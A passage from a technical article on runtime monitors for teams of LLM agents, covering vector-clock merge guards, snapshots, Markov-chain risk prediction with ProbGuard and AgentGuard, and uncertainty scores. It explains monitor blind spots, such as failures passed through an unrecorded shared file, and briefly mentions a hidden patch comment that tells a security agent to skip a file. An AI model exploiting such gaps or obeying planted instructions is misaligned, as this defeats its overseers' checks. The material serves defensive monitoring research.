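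At C4, the Committer's count for the TestRunner is 4, so its latest visible test event is T4. In the row for that event, the version is 1 and the "since" formula is true. The Security row also passes both checks, so the guard permits the merge. The failure, T6, is not visible because its number is higher than 4. After C6, the count is 7 and the "since" formula in the new row is false, so the same guard would block a merge.

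Now suppose the TestRunner sends the failure report to the Orchestrator instead, and it arrives just before the Orchestrator makes its proposal. The Orchestrator's clock is (3, 7, 0, 0) after it receives the report and (4, 7, 0, 0) when it sends the proposal. The proposal's clock is now ahead in the TestRunner's entry as well, so the Committer's monitor copies the row with the failure. The guard then blocks the merge, even if the Orchestrator's language model wrote a proposal that doesn't mention the report.

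### What the proof covers

Bollig proves that once an agent's monitor has processed an event, it has computed the correct value of each formula at that event under the causal order. The central step shows why taking the higher TestRunner count and its row is correct when merging on receipt of a message. The TestRunner events visible to any agent are always the first few in the TestRunner's history, so if the sender can see the first seven and the receiver the first four, together they can see the first seven.

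The proof assistant Lean has checked the definitions and the theorem. The Lean proof describes tables as mathematical functions and does not cover the Python program or the size of the stored data. The theorem assumes that each receipt comes with the table from the matching send, and that the stored values are those of the actual run. If the TestRunner wrongly records "passed", the monitor will pass on the mistake. The causal order includes only messages that the framework records. If the TestRunner writes its failure to a shared file and the Committer reads the file, the guard will not take the failure into account unless an engineer has set up the write and the read to be recorded as messages.

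### Time and message size

Bollig measured the complete merge guard with four agents. It took 0.047 milliseconds for a local event, 0.069 for a send and 0.072 for a receipt, with about 1.2 kilobytes of monitor data per message. A language model usually takes seconds to reply, so the monitor adds almost nothing to the running time.

Larger artificial guards show how the cost grows. Each combines a number of comparisons with values at another agent.

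| Agents | Comparisons | Variables | Time per receipt | Data per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 0.154 ms | 1.1 KB |
| 32 | 16 | 4 | 0.557 ms | 17.0 KB |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 0.102 ms | 1.9 KB |
| 8 | 64 | 4 | 0.764 ms | 14.1 KB |
| 8 | 128 | 1 | 1.448 ms | 27.3 KB |
| 8 | 128 | 128 | 2.903 ms | 58.0 KB |

With sixteen times as many agents, the message data grows about fifteenfold, because every message carries a row for each agent. PT-DTL keeps its clocks smaller by leaving out processes that appear in no formula. Only the TestRunner and the Security agent appear by name in the merge guard, so two of the four counts are unnecessary.

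The test ran the monitor on prepared events, without a language model. The times exclude encoding and sending the messages. These times are for a multi-agent monitor, but they do not measure how many bad merges it would prevent in a real team.

### Guards written by a coding agent

Bollig also tested whether a coding agent could write guards from short descriptions. He used OpenAI's Codex with the model GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort, and gave it each of two tasks three times. Its guide to ZipperGen contained an example of reading another agent's variable, but none of the temporal operators.

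In the first task, the last of four participants in a chain had to report a coin toss stored at the first, while the messages between them contained only a meaningless token. All three workflows were correct. In the second task, the first participant recorded three status updates before the chain of messages began. A pass had to stay valid through later checking, and a failure had to cancel it. In two runs, the coding agent found the "since" operator in the software's documentation. In the third, it guessed the operator's name wrongly, and the validator suggested the right one. The agent then put "since" outside the brackets, so the formula followed the wrong participant's history. Tests the agent had written exposed the error, and it corrected the guard.

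All three final workflows gave the right answer for all 27 possible sequences of three updates. Six runs on two small tasks are too few to establish how often a coding agent gets guards right, and neither task required the agent to check that a result was about the proposed version. The misplaced "since" in the third run was valid code, which is a good reason to test generated guards on complete histories.

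### Merges that a better-informed observer would stop

In the run above, the Committer followed the rule, but the broken patch is still in the main branch. The guard also doesn't show how old the Committer's information is. If the TestRunner crashes after a pass, its latest visible status stays "passed" indefinitely.

An engineer can narrow the gap by making the Committer ask the TestRunner for its current status before every merge. In the run above, the question would reach the TestRunner as T8 and the answer would leave as T9. The answer contains the TestRunner's row as of T9, which includes the effect of the failure at T6, so the guard blocks the merge even if the original report is still in transit. This check adds one exchange of messages per merge and prevents all merges while the TestRunner is down. It would still miss a failure after T9.

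### Why the counts can't stay finite

The counts in a vector clock grow for as long as the agents run, so the monitor isn't strictly a finite-state machine. In practice, the length of the run limits the counts, and an ordinary integer is large enough. Vector clocks solve the *gossip problem*, which is to decide, each time a message is received, for each other process, whether the sender has more recent information about it than the receiver does. *Gossiping in Message-Passing Systems* (Bollig, Fortin and Gastin, 2018) proves that no deterministic finite-state protocol can solve this problem in general if there are at least three processes and no limit on the number of messages in transit.

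The proof idea also applies to the code-review team. Suppose the TestRunner alternates between passes and failures. It sends the passes straight to the Committer and the failures to the Orchestrator, which forwards them. The Committer first receives k passes, then the forwarded failures. The first k − 1 failures are older than the latest pass, and the k-th is newer. If the messages aren't numbered, the Committer has to remember k to identify the newer failure. But a finite-state machine must be in the same state for two different values of k. It then gives the same answers for the failures that follow, although the correct answers differ.

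Deterministic finite-state protocols exist if every channel can hold only a fixed number of messages. Bollig and colleagues also construct a finite-state protocol for unlimited channels, but it has to guess, and it rejects every run in which a guess was wrong. Acceptance depends on the states at the end of the run, when all channels are empty, so a Committer that has to decide during the run can't rely on a guess that may turn out to be wrong.

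### Snapshots of the whole team

Another way to deal with missing information is to collect it in a *consistent snapshot*, which combines one recorded state of each agent with the messages in transit. If a snapshot includes the receipt of a message, it must also include its sending. In Chandy and Lamport's algorithm, one agent records its state and sends a marker on each outgoing channel. Every other agent records its state when its first marker arrives, then sends markers on its own outgoing channels. Messages that reach an agent after it has recorded its state, but before the marker on the same channel, count as in transit. The algorithm requires channels to deliver messages in order, but CPL does not. It also adds messages to the system, whereas vector clocks are attached to messages that the agents send anyway.

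In *Stateful Monitoring and Responsible Deployment of AI Agents*, Biswas proposes taking snapshots of teams of AI agents. Each agent has a coordinator and a program that logs its state changes and messages. If the clocks are synchronized, the snapshot at time t consists of the logs of all relevant agents up to t, with an allowance for any remaining difference between clocks. The paper reports no experiments.

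Snapshots work well for conditions that stay true once they become true, which Biswas calls stable. An example is "the TestRunner has finished its task and the Committer has merged version 1". Snapshots can't reliably be used to answer questions such as "what was the TestRunner's status when the Committer merged?", because there may be no snapshot of that moment. Checking the merge rule requires answering a question of this kind.

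A snapshot may also show a combination of states that never existed at any one time. Suppose the TestRunner records "passed" at 10:00, a test fails at 10:03, and the Security agent records the patch as "cleared" at 10:05. A snapshot can contain both "passed" and "cleared", although the two were never true together. If no message connects the failure to the clearance, the snapshot is still consistent. Biswas therefore describes snapshots as states that "might have occurred".

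Snapshots can find deadlocks, which guards miss. Suppose the Committer is waiting for a test result, the TestRunner is waiting for a patch, and no message is in transit. No further event occurs, so no agent evaluates a guard. Because a deadlock is a stable condition, a monitor with a timer can find it by taking a snapshot after a long silence.

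## Predicting a violation before it happens

The merge guard acts at the moment of the merge, and a snapshot finds a deadlock that already exists. To warn earlier, a monitor must estimate what the team will probably do next. An engineer can base this estimate on past runs by counting how often each state led to each of the others.

### From counts to a risk

A *Markov chain* is a state machine whose transition probabilities depend only on the current state. The simplest estimate of the probability of going from state s to state s′ is the number of times the team made that transition divided by the number of times it left s.

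An invented chain for the code-review team has four states. In Working, the team prepares and reviews a patch. In Rework, it revises a patch that a reviewer has sent back. A run ends in Done when a merge follows the merge rule and in Unsafe when a merge breaks it. The log contains 76 runs, all starting in Working.

| From | to Working | to Rework | to Done | to Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working (100 departures) | – | 30 (0.3) | 60 (0.6) | 10 (0.1) |
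| Rework (30 departures) | 24 (0.8) | – | – | 6 (0.2) |

Let x_W be the probability that a run now in Working will ever reach Unsafe, and x_R the same for Rework. A run can reach Unsafe directly or through the other state, which gives two linear equations:

x_W = 0.1 + 0.3 x_R

x_R = 0.2 + 0.8 x_W

Substituting the second equation into the first gives x_W = 0.16 + 0.24 x_W. The risk is therefore 0.16/0.76, or about 0.21, from Working and about 0.37 from Rework. The first figure matches the log, in which 16 of the 76 runs ended in Unsafe.

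Larger chains need one equation per state. If the matrix Q holds the transitions among the states that don't end the run, and the vector r holds the direct transitions to Unsafe, the risks are

x = (I − Q)⁻¹ r.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) applies this classical method to agent traces and also gives the risk of a violation within d steps as (I − Qᵈ)(I − Q)⁻¹ r. Starting from the Working state, the risk is 0.10 within one step, 0.16 within two and 0.18 within three. A team that runs for weeks needs such a limit because, if no state like Done ends the run and every state can eventually lead to a violation, the risk without a limit is 1 from every state.

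### Choosing the alert threshold

Suppose the monitor raises an alert when the chance of staying safe is below 0.7. That chance is 0.79 in the Working state and 0.63 in the Rework state, so the monitor raises an alert whenever the team enters Rework.

Even if the probabilities are exactly right, 63% of the runs with an alert would have ended safely without intervention. The alert comes before only 53% of the violations, because the other runs go directly from Working to a violation. Raising the requirement to 0.8 would cover those too, but the monitor would then raise an alert at the start of every run. This chain has only two risk values, so a finer threshold can't help until the engineer splits the states.

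The threshold for pausing the team can be based on the relative harm of a bad merge and a pause. If pausing reliably prevents a violation, it is worthwhile when the risk multiplied by the harm from a bad merge exceeds the harm from the pause. For example, if a bad merge does ten times as much harm as a pause, the break-even risk is 0.1, so the monitor should pause the team when the estimated chance of staying safe falls below 0.9. The calculation depends on accurate risk estimates.

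### How ProbGuard learns its chain

ProbGuard, which Wang and colleagues first posted in August 2025 and revised for the ASE software-engineering conference of October 2026, follows this approach. Its states are vectors of yes-or-no predicates taken from the safety rule, and the objective is that the run never reaches a vector marked unsafe. In the stove example, the agent left the state "stove off, agent in the kitchen" 184 times and turned the stove on in 31 of those cases, a probability of 16.85%.

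With few traces, many possible transitions have a count of zero. ProbGuard can add a small constant α to the counts, a technique called Laplace smoothing, but only for transitions that an expert has declared valid. If n_ij is the number of transitions from state i to state j, n_i is the number of departures from i, and k_i is the number of valid next states, then

P(j | i) = (n_ij + α) / (n_i + k_i α)

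for valid transitions and 0 for all others. Wang and colleagues set α to 1. In the code-review chain, with two valid transitions out of Rework, the probability of moving to Unsafe would change from 6/30 to 7/32. A direct transition from Rework to Done would stay at 0, because the team can't merge a patch properly without a new review.

Some rules depend on more than the current predicates. For rules with a deadline, ProbGuard runs a counter alongside the chain, like the one for answers within k steps, and computes the risk for each pair of a chain state and a counter value. An engineer could handle the merge rule the same way, by pairing the chain with the five-state monitor for the two reviews. The prediction would then take into account whether the tests have passed since the last change.

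### How many traces the guarantee requires

Wang and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the estimated probability of staying safe is within ε of the true probability, with confidence of at least 1 − δ. This is hard to guarantee because small errors in single transitions can add up to a large error in the final risk. The proof uses bounds from *Global PAC Bounds for Learning Discrete Time Markov Chains* (Bazille, Genest and colleagues, 2020).

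Suppose a car stays in the same abstract state almost all the time. At each step, it has a 0.00001 chance of moving to a safe final state and the same chance of moving to an unsafe one, so its risk of ending in the unsafe state is 50%. If the chance of the unsafe move is wrongly estimated as 0.00002, the computed risk rises to 67%. A *conditioning number* B bounds how much a chain can amplify such errors.

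The proof has three steps:

1. Enough visits to a state bring its estimated transition probabilities within ε/B of the true ones, with a chance of error of at most δ/|S|, where |S| is the number of states.
2. Adding up these chances over all states gives at most δ.
3. The chain amplifies the errors by at most B, so the final error is at most ε.

The required number of visits to each state i is

n_i ≥ (1.1 B)² · (2/ε²) · ln(2|S|/δ) · [¼ − (max_j |½ − n_ij/n_i| − ⅔ε)²].

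The expression in square brackets is at most ¼, so about 350 visits to each state are enough with eight states, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and B = 1. With B = 10, the number can rise to about 35,000.

For the household agent, Wang and colleagues measured values of B from 1 to 481 and calculated that the guarantee would require between 530 and about 100,000 traces. For driving, B was between 10⁷ and 10⁸, which made the requirement impractical, so they dropped the smoothing and used plain shares. This gives a weaker guarantee that covers only the property the monitor checks. It requires 185 to 1,016 traces, but relies on the assumption that any transition missing from the traces is impossible.

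Their experiments used 30 traces per scenario or task, so the guarantee does not cover any of the results below. They acknowledge this and present the experiments as a test of whether the warnings are useful with little data.

### The query and the response

At each decision, ProbGuard maps the current situation to its abstract state and looks up the probability of staying safe. If the probability is below the threshold θ, the monitor intervenes. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, solves the equations that give these probabilities. Solving them anew each time took an average of 430 milliseconds for the household agent, but the chain doesn't change during the run, so ProbGuard can compute the value for every state in advance. A decision then took 5 to 8 milliseconds with the smallest chains, 28 with 16 states, and less than 50 with 32. In the driving system, the overhead was about 101 milliseconds,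 so Wang and colleagues suggest checking only once every ten control cycles.

When ProbGuard predicts a violation, it halts the agent in *stop* mode. In *reflect* mode, it adds a warning to the prompt that names the rule, the current abstract state and the transition behind the prediction. The agent can then change its plan or carry on.

### Warnings in the driving simulator

The driving experiments used Apollo, which combines neural networks with hand-written control logic and has no language model. The table gives the average number of seconds between the first warning and the violation. REDriver is an earlier predictor that measures how close variables such as speed and distance are to breaking a rule. The table shows its results at the strictest of its three published settings.

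| Scenario | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.7 | REDriver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop at a yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| 2. Stop at a red light | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 | 3.30 |
| 3. Avoid a collision | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 | 0.77 |
| 4. Stop at a red light | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 | 3.53 |
| 5. Stop at a red light | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 | 8.04 |
| 6. Avoid a collision | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 | 1.71 |
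| 7. Stop in a traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| False alarms on safe runs | 0% | 75% | 100% | – |

ProbGuard warned before every violation. At the threshold that produced no false alarms, the earliest warning came 15.84 seconds ahead, but three of the seven came less than a second ahead. The warning in scenario 4 came a hundredth of a second ahead, too late for any response. The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, requires θ = 0.7, where ProbGuard also raised an alarm in every safe run.

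When allowed no false alarms, ProbGuard warned earlier than REDriver in two scenarios, at the same time in two and later in three. The comparison doesn't show which predictor is better, because it includes no false-alarm rate for REDriver.

### Halting or re-prompting a household agent

The household agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, on simulated tasks.

| Response | Threshold θ | Unsafe | Task completed |
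|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Reflect | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The strictest halting reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but the agent then completed only about a sixth as many tasks as before. Re-prompting at the same threshold reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the original completion rate. Re-prompting was also safer and more productive than halting at θ = 0.5. An early warning gives the agent time to correct itself, unless the monitor halts it at every alert.

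The two modes could work together for the Committer. It could receive a warning that the patch has been reworked and needs a new test, while the merge guard still blocks any merge that breaks the rule.

### AgentGuard and the difference between choices and chances

ProbGuard's chain treats everything the agent does as random. A *Markov decision process* separates the agent's actions from their outcomes. In each state, the agent chooses an action, and a probability distribution for that state and action gives the probability of each possible next state. A *policy* specifies which action the agent takes in each state. Once the policy is fixed, only the outcomes of actions are random, so the process becomes a Markov chain, as *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) explains.

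Suppose the team in Rework can either test the new version again or propose it at once. Testing leads back to Working with probability 0.95 and to Unsafe with 0.05. Proposing at once leads to each with probability 0.5. If the team tests in two out of three cases, the average is 0.8 and 0.2, as in the original chain. Other policies give other risks:

| Choice in Rework | Risk from Working | Risk from Rework |
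|---|---|---|
| Always test | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Test in two out of three cases | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Always propose at once | 0.29 | 0.65 |

The first and last rows are the minimum and maximum risk, which model checkers write as P_min and P_max. The maximum holds even if the team's habits change, as long as the outcome probabilities of each action stay the same. An engineer can also compare the rows to see which choice to restrict.

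In *AgentGuard*, Koohestani (2025) proposes learning such a process while the agent runs. His software turns tool calls into transitions and updates the estimated probabilities. A background thread periodically passes the model to Storm, another probabilistic model checker, which computes values such as the maximum probability of success or the minimum expected number of steps to completion. If a value crosses a limit, the software can alert a person or trigger an automatic response.

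The proof of concept connects this software to RepairAgent, an agent that fixes bugs. It shows that the parts fit together, but Koohestani reports no measurements of how well the predictions matched later failures. Developers also have to define the states by hand. In his example of a learned pattern, after forming a hypothesis, RepairAgent searches the code 75% of the time and looks for similar calls 25% of the time. These percentages describe the agent's policy, meaning how it chooses actions, and P_max ignores them. A low P_max for success is therefore a strong warning, since even the best choices would probably fail, but this agent may still fail when P_max is high.

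*TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hand-written states with a decision tree. At each branch, the software picks the yes-or-no question that best separates situations in which the agent called different tools next. The researchers suggest warning when the minimum probability of failure exceeds a limit. For the code-review team, the minimum would be the wrong number to watch, and the maximum would be a more cautious choice. The minimum risk from Rework is only 0.20, because it assumes that the team always tests, so a limit of 0.3 would raise no alert about a team that usually proposes at once.

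Their prototype also flags runs that are improbable under the learned model. They tested this on a simple file-handling agent, using 1,000 randomised normal traces and 1,000 with planted anomalies. The prototype detected unusual trace lengths and unusual ratios of reads to writes, but it raised many false alarms for the ratios. They plan to reduce these by splitting states that are too coarse.

### Does the next step depend only on the current state?

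If the risk depends on history that the state omits, the chain averages over different situations. Suppose that 20 of the 30 departures from Rework followed a first revision and 10 followed a later one, with one move to Unsafe in the first group and five in the second. The true probabilities are 0.05 and 0.5, but the chain uses 0.2 for both. The monitor would disturb the team after a harmless first revision and understate the danger after a later one. ProbGuard's guarantee doesn't cover this error.

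An engineer can test for such memory by fitting a second chain whose probabilities depend on the last two states. The second chain always fits the data at least as well, so the comparison has to penalise its extra parameters. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* uses the Akaike information criterion:

Δ = −2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) + 2(k₂ − k₁),

where ℓ is the logarithm of the data's probability under each chain and k is the number of free parameters. The simpler chain passes if Δ is positive. In 15 synthetic collections of traces with two-step memory, this test rejected the simple chain every time. A test that compared only the distribution of times to success never did, so a chain can get the timing right and still have the wrong structure.

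The paper's validation uses only synthetic traces, most of them from true Markov chains, so it doesn't show that real agents behave like Markov chains. The SWE-agent data suggest they don't, since the last two activities predicted the next one better than the last activity alone.

The Markov assumption can hold by design. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the model only the current state in each prompt, so its choice can't depend on anything earlier. Most agents work from a growing conversation, but the engineer can add the relevant history to the state, for example by using separate states for first and later revisions. Alergia, which Lopez-Miguel and colleagues use to learn Markov chains from agent traces, splits some states this way automatically. If the current state is still hidden, the monitor has to track a belief, which is a probability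 distribution over the possible states.

### Does the team still behave as it did in training?

A new language model, a changed prompt or an attacker can make old counts misleading. ProbGuard learns its chain before deployment and doesn't update it during the run. AgentGuard does update its chain, but the old counts can delay the correction. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 departures from a state led to a violation, and that a model update raises the true probability from 2% to 20%. After 100 more departures, 20 of which lead to a violation, the pooled estimate is still only 3.6%. Discarding old counts after an update avoids this delay, but leaves the monitor with little data while the team's behaviour is still unfamiliar.

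The monitor's interventions change the data too. If a warning in Rework usually makes the team test again, new traces will contain fewer bad merges after Rework. A chain fitted to those traces will show a lower risk, the warnings will stop, and the bad merges may return. The log has to record every intervention so that the engineer can estimate the risk with and without intervention.

### Do rare violations appear in the data?

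If one in 10,000 departures leads to a violation, a few dozen traces will almost certainly contain none. Unsmoothed shares then give a risk of zero, and Koohestani and colleagues deliberately treat such unseen transitions as absent. Smoothing gives an estimate of 1/32, or about 3%, for a state with 30 departures and two valid next states. That is over 300 times too high, because the estimate comes from the constant α and not from any observed violation.

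In the invented log, six of the 30 departures from Rework lead to Unsafe. The method in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* gives a 95% interval of 0.09 to 0.35 for the probability of that transition. If the other moves from Rework lead back to Working and the probabilities from Working stay as they are, an alert in Rework requires this probability to be above about 0.14. The interval includes values on both sides of that threshold, so the 30 departures don't settle whether the monitor should raise an alert in Rework.

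An engineer can observe more violations by running the team in a test environment with deliberately faulty patches. The engineer must not add the resulting transition counts directly to the chain, because faulty patches are much more common in the test environment than in ordinary work.

### Several agents in one chain

For a team, the state has to describe all the agents together, which makes the chain much larger. Separate chains for each agent are smaller, but an engineer can't multiply their risks unless the agents' errors are independent. Suppose the TestRunner and the Security agent each miss 10% of a certain kind of fault. Both miss 1% of these faults if their errors are independent, but 10% if they use the same language model and fail on the same patches. To tell these cases apart, the engineer needs data on how often both agents miss the same fault.

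The probabilities in a joint chain also depend on how fast each task runs. If the tests usually finish before the scan, most runs pass through the state "tests passed, scan running". With a slower test server, most runs would pass through "scan cleared, tests running" instead, even though no agent has changed its behaviour. An engineer can model the order of events as a choice in a Markov decision process instead of assigning it a probability. The maximum risk then covers every order, but the monitor raises more alerts.

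The states must also contain the same information in training and during the run. A central monitor that has access to a failure report in transit can assign a high risk to the coming merge. The Committer's own monitor doesn't have that report yet, so its chain's states must include only what has reached the Committer.

A single decision process also treats the whole team as one decision-maker. Its minimum risk assumes that all agents choose well together, and its maximum assumes that they all choose badly. If an attacker controls only the Security agent, the relevant risk lies between the two, because the Security agent chooses as badly as possible while the others choose as well as possible. *Stochastic games* describe such situations, and Koohestani names them as future work for multi-agent systems. The published tests of ProbGuard, AgentGuard and TriCEGAR each involve a single agent or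 vehicle, so there is no measured warning time or false-alarm rate for a team.

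## Adding measures of uncertainty

The risk calculations for a Markov chain assume that the team's current state is known and that every event in the log is labeled correctly. Neither assumption is certain to hold when the events come from language models. Engineers use "uncertainty" for both problems and two others, and each of the four needs its own measure.

### Four doubts about one message

Suppose the Security agent writes "no critical issues found", the log records the event "cleared", and the Committer merges the patch. A monitor could be wrong about this run in four ways.

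- The agent's language model may have been close to writing the opposite.
- The agent may have drifted from its task, for example because a comment hidden in the patch told it to skip a file. The monitor reads only the message, so it can't observe this directly.
- The estimated probability that a bad merge follows a clearance comes from a limited number of past runs.
- The full message may have been "no critical issues found in the files I could open", so that "cleared" is the wrong label.

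| Doubt about | Measure | Where it enters the monitor | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| the model's output | token probabilities, semantic entropy or stated confidence | as an extra field of the event | a better model or more information in the prompt |
| the current state | a belief over the possible states | in place of a single current state | more observations in the same run |
| the transition probabilities | an interval around each estimate | in the risk calculation | more past runs |
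| the event label | error rates measured on events that people have labelled | between the raw log and the state machine | structured output from tools |

The third kind of uncertainty already appeared in the chain with the states Working and Rework, where the interval for the probability of moving from Rework to Unsafe ran from 0.09 to 0.35. Putting each end of that interval into the equations gives a risk from Rework between 0.25 and 0.52, compared with the single estimate of 0.37. ProbGuard's sample-size guarantee covers only this kind of uncertainty. A thousand more runs would narrow the interval, but they wouldn't show whether the Security agent is working properly today.

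### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The log-probability of a reply y with T tokens, given the prompt x, is

log P(y | x) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x), with t from 1 to T.

If every token has probability 0.9, a reply of five tokens has probability 0.59 and a reply of fifty tokens has probability 0.005. Researchers therefore usually divide the log-probability by the number of tokens, which corresponds to a probability of 0.9 per token in both cases. A related measure, token entropy, is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. *LProp* (2026) defines it as an average over all positions in the reply.

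These measures describe the choice of words. A model may divide its probability between "cleared", "safe" and "no issues", although all three mean the same here. *Why Semantic Entropy Fails* (2026) objects that token entropy reflects this ambiguity in wording and can miss whether a whole answer is coherent. A model can also give a high probability to a fluent sentence that is false. The measures are also difficult to use in practice because most frontier models do not consistently provide token probabilities, as Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*.

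### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy removes the problem of wording. The engineer asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning, and computes

H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c),

where p(c) is the share of answers with meaning c. If the Security agent answers "cleared" seven times and "critical" three times, H is 0.88 bits. If it answers "cleared" ten times in different words, H is 0.

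A model that doesn't recognise a vulnerability can miss it ten times out of ten, so an entropy of 0 doesn't mean that the patch is safe. How well the measure works also depends on the questions. In *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), semantic entropy for a very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, had an AUROC of 0.77 on one benchmark and 0.54 on another. *AUROC* is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

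The method takes a lot of computation when applied to agents. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that taking k samples at each of T steps requires about k × T generations. Repeating a whole run may be impossible, because a run that sends a message or deletes a file changes the environment for the next one. Actions are also harder to group than sentences, because two merge commands that differ in one option may have the same effect or very different ones.

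### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers and a guarantee about how often the set contains the correct one. Suppose people have checked 99 past patches, and the Security agent gave each patch a probability for each label, "cleared" and "critical". The engineer scores each patch as 1 minus the probability the agent gave to the correct label. For a 90% guarantee, the cutoff is the 90th smallest of the 99 scores. If the cutoff is 0.8, the set for a new patch contains every label with a probability of at least 0.2.

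If the agent assigns a probability of 0.7 to "cleared" and 0.3 to "critical", the set contains both labels, so the monitor has no basis for a decision. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the set contains only "cleared". Over many patches, at least 90% of the sets contain the correct label, even if the agent's probabilities are inaccurate.

That 90% is an average over all sets and doesn't apply to each one. If half the sets contain both labels, those sets are always right, so the sets with a single label need to be right only 80% of the time to reach that average. A set that contains only "cleared" can therefore be right much less than 90% of the time.

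The guarantee also requires the new case to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that their joint probabilities don't depend on their order. Lin and colleagues note that this fails for agents, whose steps depend on what happened earlier. Even if the guarantee held at each of ten decisions, with a 10% chance of a wrong set each time, the chance of at least one wrong set could be as high as 100%. In *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment*, the revised version of their position paper, Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025) recommend conformal prediction for whole teams but acknowledge that it is not yet widely used there.

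### How well these scores predict failure

Oh and colleagues tested two token measures and the agent's stated confidence on τ²-bench, the benchmark of simulated customer service. They averaged each score over all of an agent's turns and measured how well it separated failed tasks from successful ones. The last three columns give the AUROC.

| Model and tasks | Tasks completed | Token log-probability | Token entropy | Stated confidence |
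|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 51% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 52% | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 45% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 97% | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

The best result, 0.69, is too weak to justify stopping a team on the score alone, and three of the scores for Kimi-K2.5 on retail tasks are close to chance.

Lin and colleagues asked the agent at every step how likely it was to succeed in the end, and compared this stated confidence with a much simpler signal, the number of steps taken so far. HotpotQA is a set of questions that require several searches, and ALFWorld is a simulated household.

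| Model and tasks | AUROC of stated chance of success | AUROC of step count |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.591 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.533 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 0.293 | 0.768 |

In ALFWorld, successful runs finish early and failing runs continue towards the limit of 50 steps, so the step count predicts failure well. Llama's stated confidence was misleading because it tended to be higher in the runs that failed. With the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro on HotpotQA, however, the step count carried almost no information, and stated confidence ranked the runs better. Gemini was still overconfident at every step, and its stated probabilities were less accurate than those of the weaker Qwen model on the same questions.

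Overconfidence also grew during the runs. In the first ten steps in ALFWorld, Qwen's average forecast was 12 percentage points below its actual success rate. In the last ten, it was 42 points above. A single correction for the whole run would mix these errors. On HotpotQA, such a correction reduced the average calibration error (the gap between forecasts and actual success rates) from 0.125 to 0.028 but barely changed the overconfidence late in the run. This is a serious problem for the Committer because merges happen at the end of a run.

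*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents predicted success in 77% of cases but succeeded in only 22%. Asking the model to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the work was correct, gave the best calibration. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also reports overconfidence in all three methods it tests. It recommends using stated confidence only to rank cases until that confidence has been recalibrated against real outcomes.

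*GraphACM* (2026) measures how consistently an agent acts over ten runs of the same task. Across three benchmarks and three models, its average AUROC was 0.811, compared with 0.769 for stated confidence. However, it predicts whether the agent succeeds in at least half of the ten runs. This identifies tasks that are difficult for the agent, but a run-time monitor must detect whether the current run is failing. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) uses features of the entire trajectory and reports better results than its baselines on eight benchmarks, but its score comes too late to stop a merge.

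### From single steps to a whole run

Lin and colleagues use a coin to show that multiplying the probabilities of a run's steps can give the wrong probability that the run succeeds, even if every step's probability is exactly right. Suppose a run has two steps, and both succeed only if the coin lands heads. Each step succeeds with probability ½, and so does the run, but the product is ¼. If the second step instead succeeds only on tails, the product is still ¼, but the run never succeeds.

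For two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ, the exact probability that both succeed is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

In ALFWorld, steps tended to succeed or fail together. If steps had been independent, 49% of Qwen's runs would have had no wrong step in the first 20 steps, based on the product of the steps' success rates. The actual share was 62%.

With stated confidences, overconfidence often causes a larger error in the opposite direction. In a separate test with chains of four questions, Lin and colleagues found calibration errors of 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers. Multiplying the confidences raised the error to 0.36 to 0.53 for the whole chain. In the one condition where the answers' errors were correlated, overconfidence about single answers contributed about ten times as much to the error as the correlation did. An engineer should therefore correct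 the confidence of single steps before modelling how the steps depend on each other.

### A Bayesian network for insurance agents

In *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks*, Custers and Aslansefat (2026) built a monitor of this kind for a real multi-agent workflow that predicts insurance claims. A central hub passes messages between four agents. One prepares the data, one builds the predictive model, one reviews both, and one explains the result and checks it for fairness.

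The monitor turns each agent's reply into a probability in three steps:

1. It computes the average log-probability per token, sᵢ.
2. It converts this to a number between 0 and 1, qᵢ = exp(sᵢ).
3. A calibration function, fitted on validation runs, maps qᵢ to the probability that agent i completed its task.

These probabilities enter a *Bayesian network*, a graph in which each node has a table of probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. The nodes stand for successful tasks, such as preparing the data or reviewing the model. The joint probability is the product of the tables:

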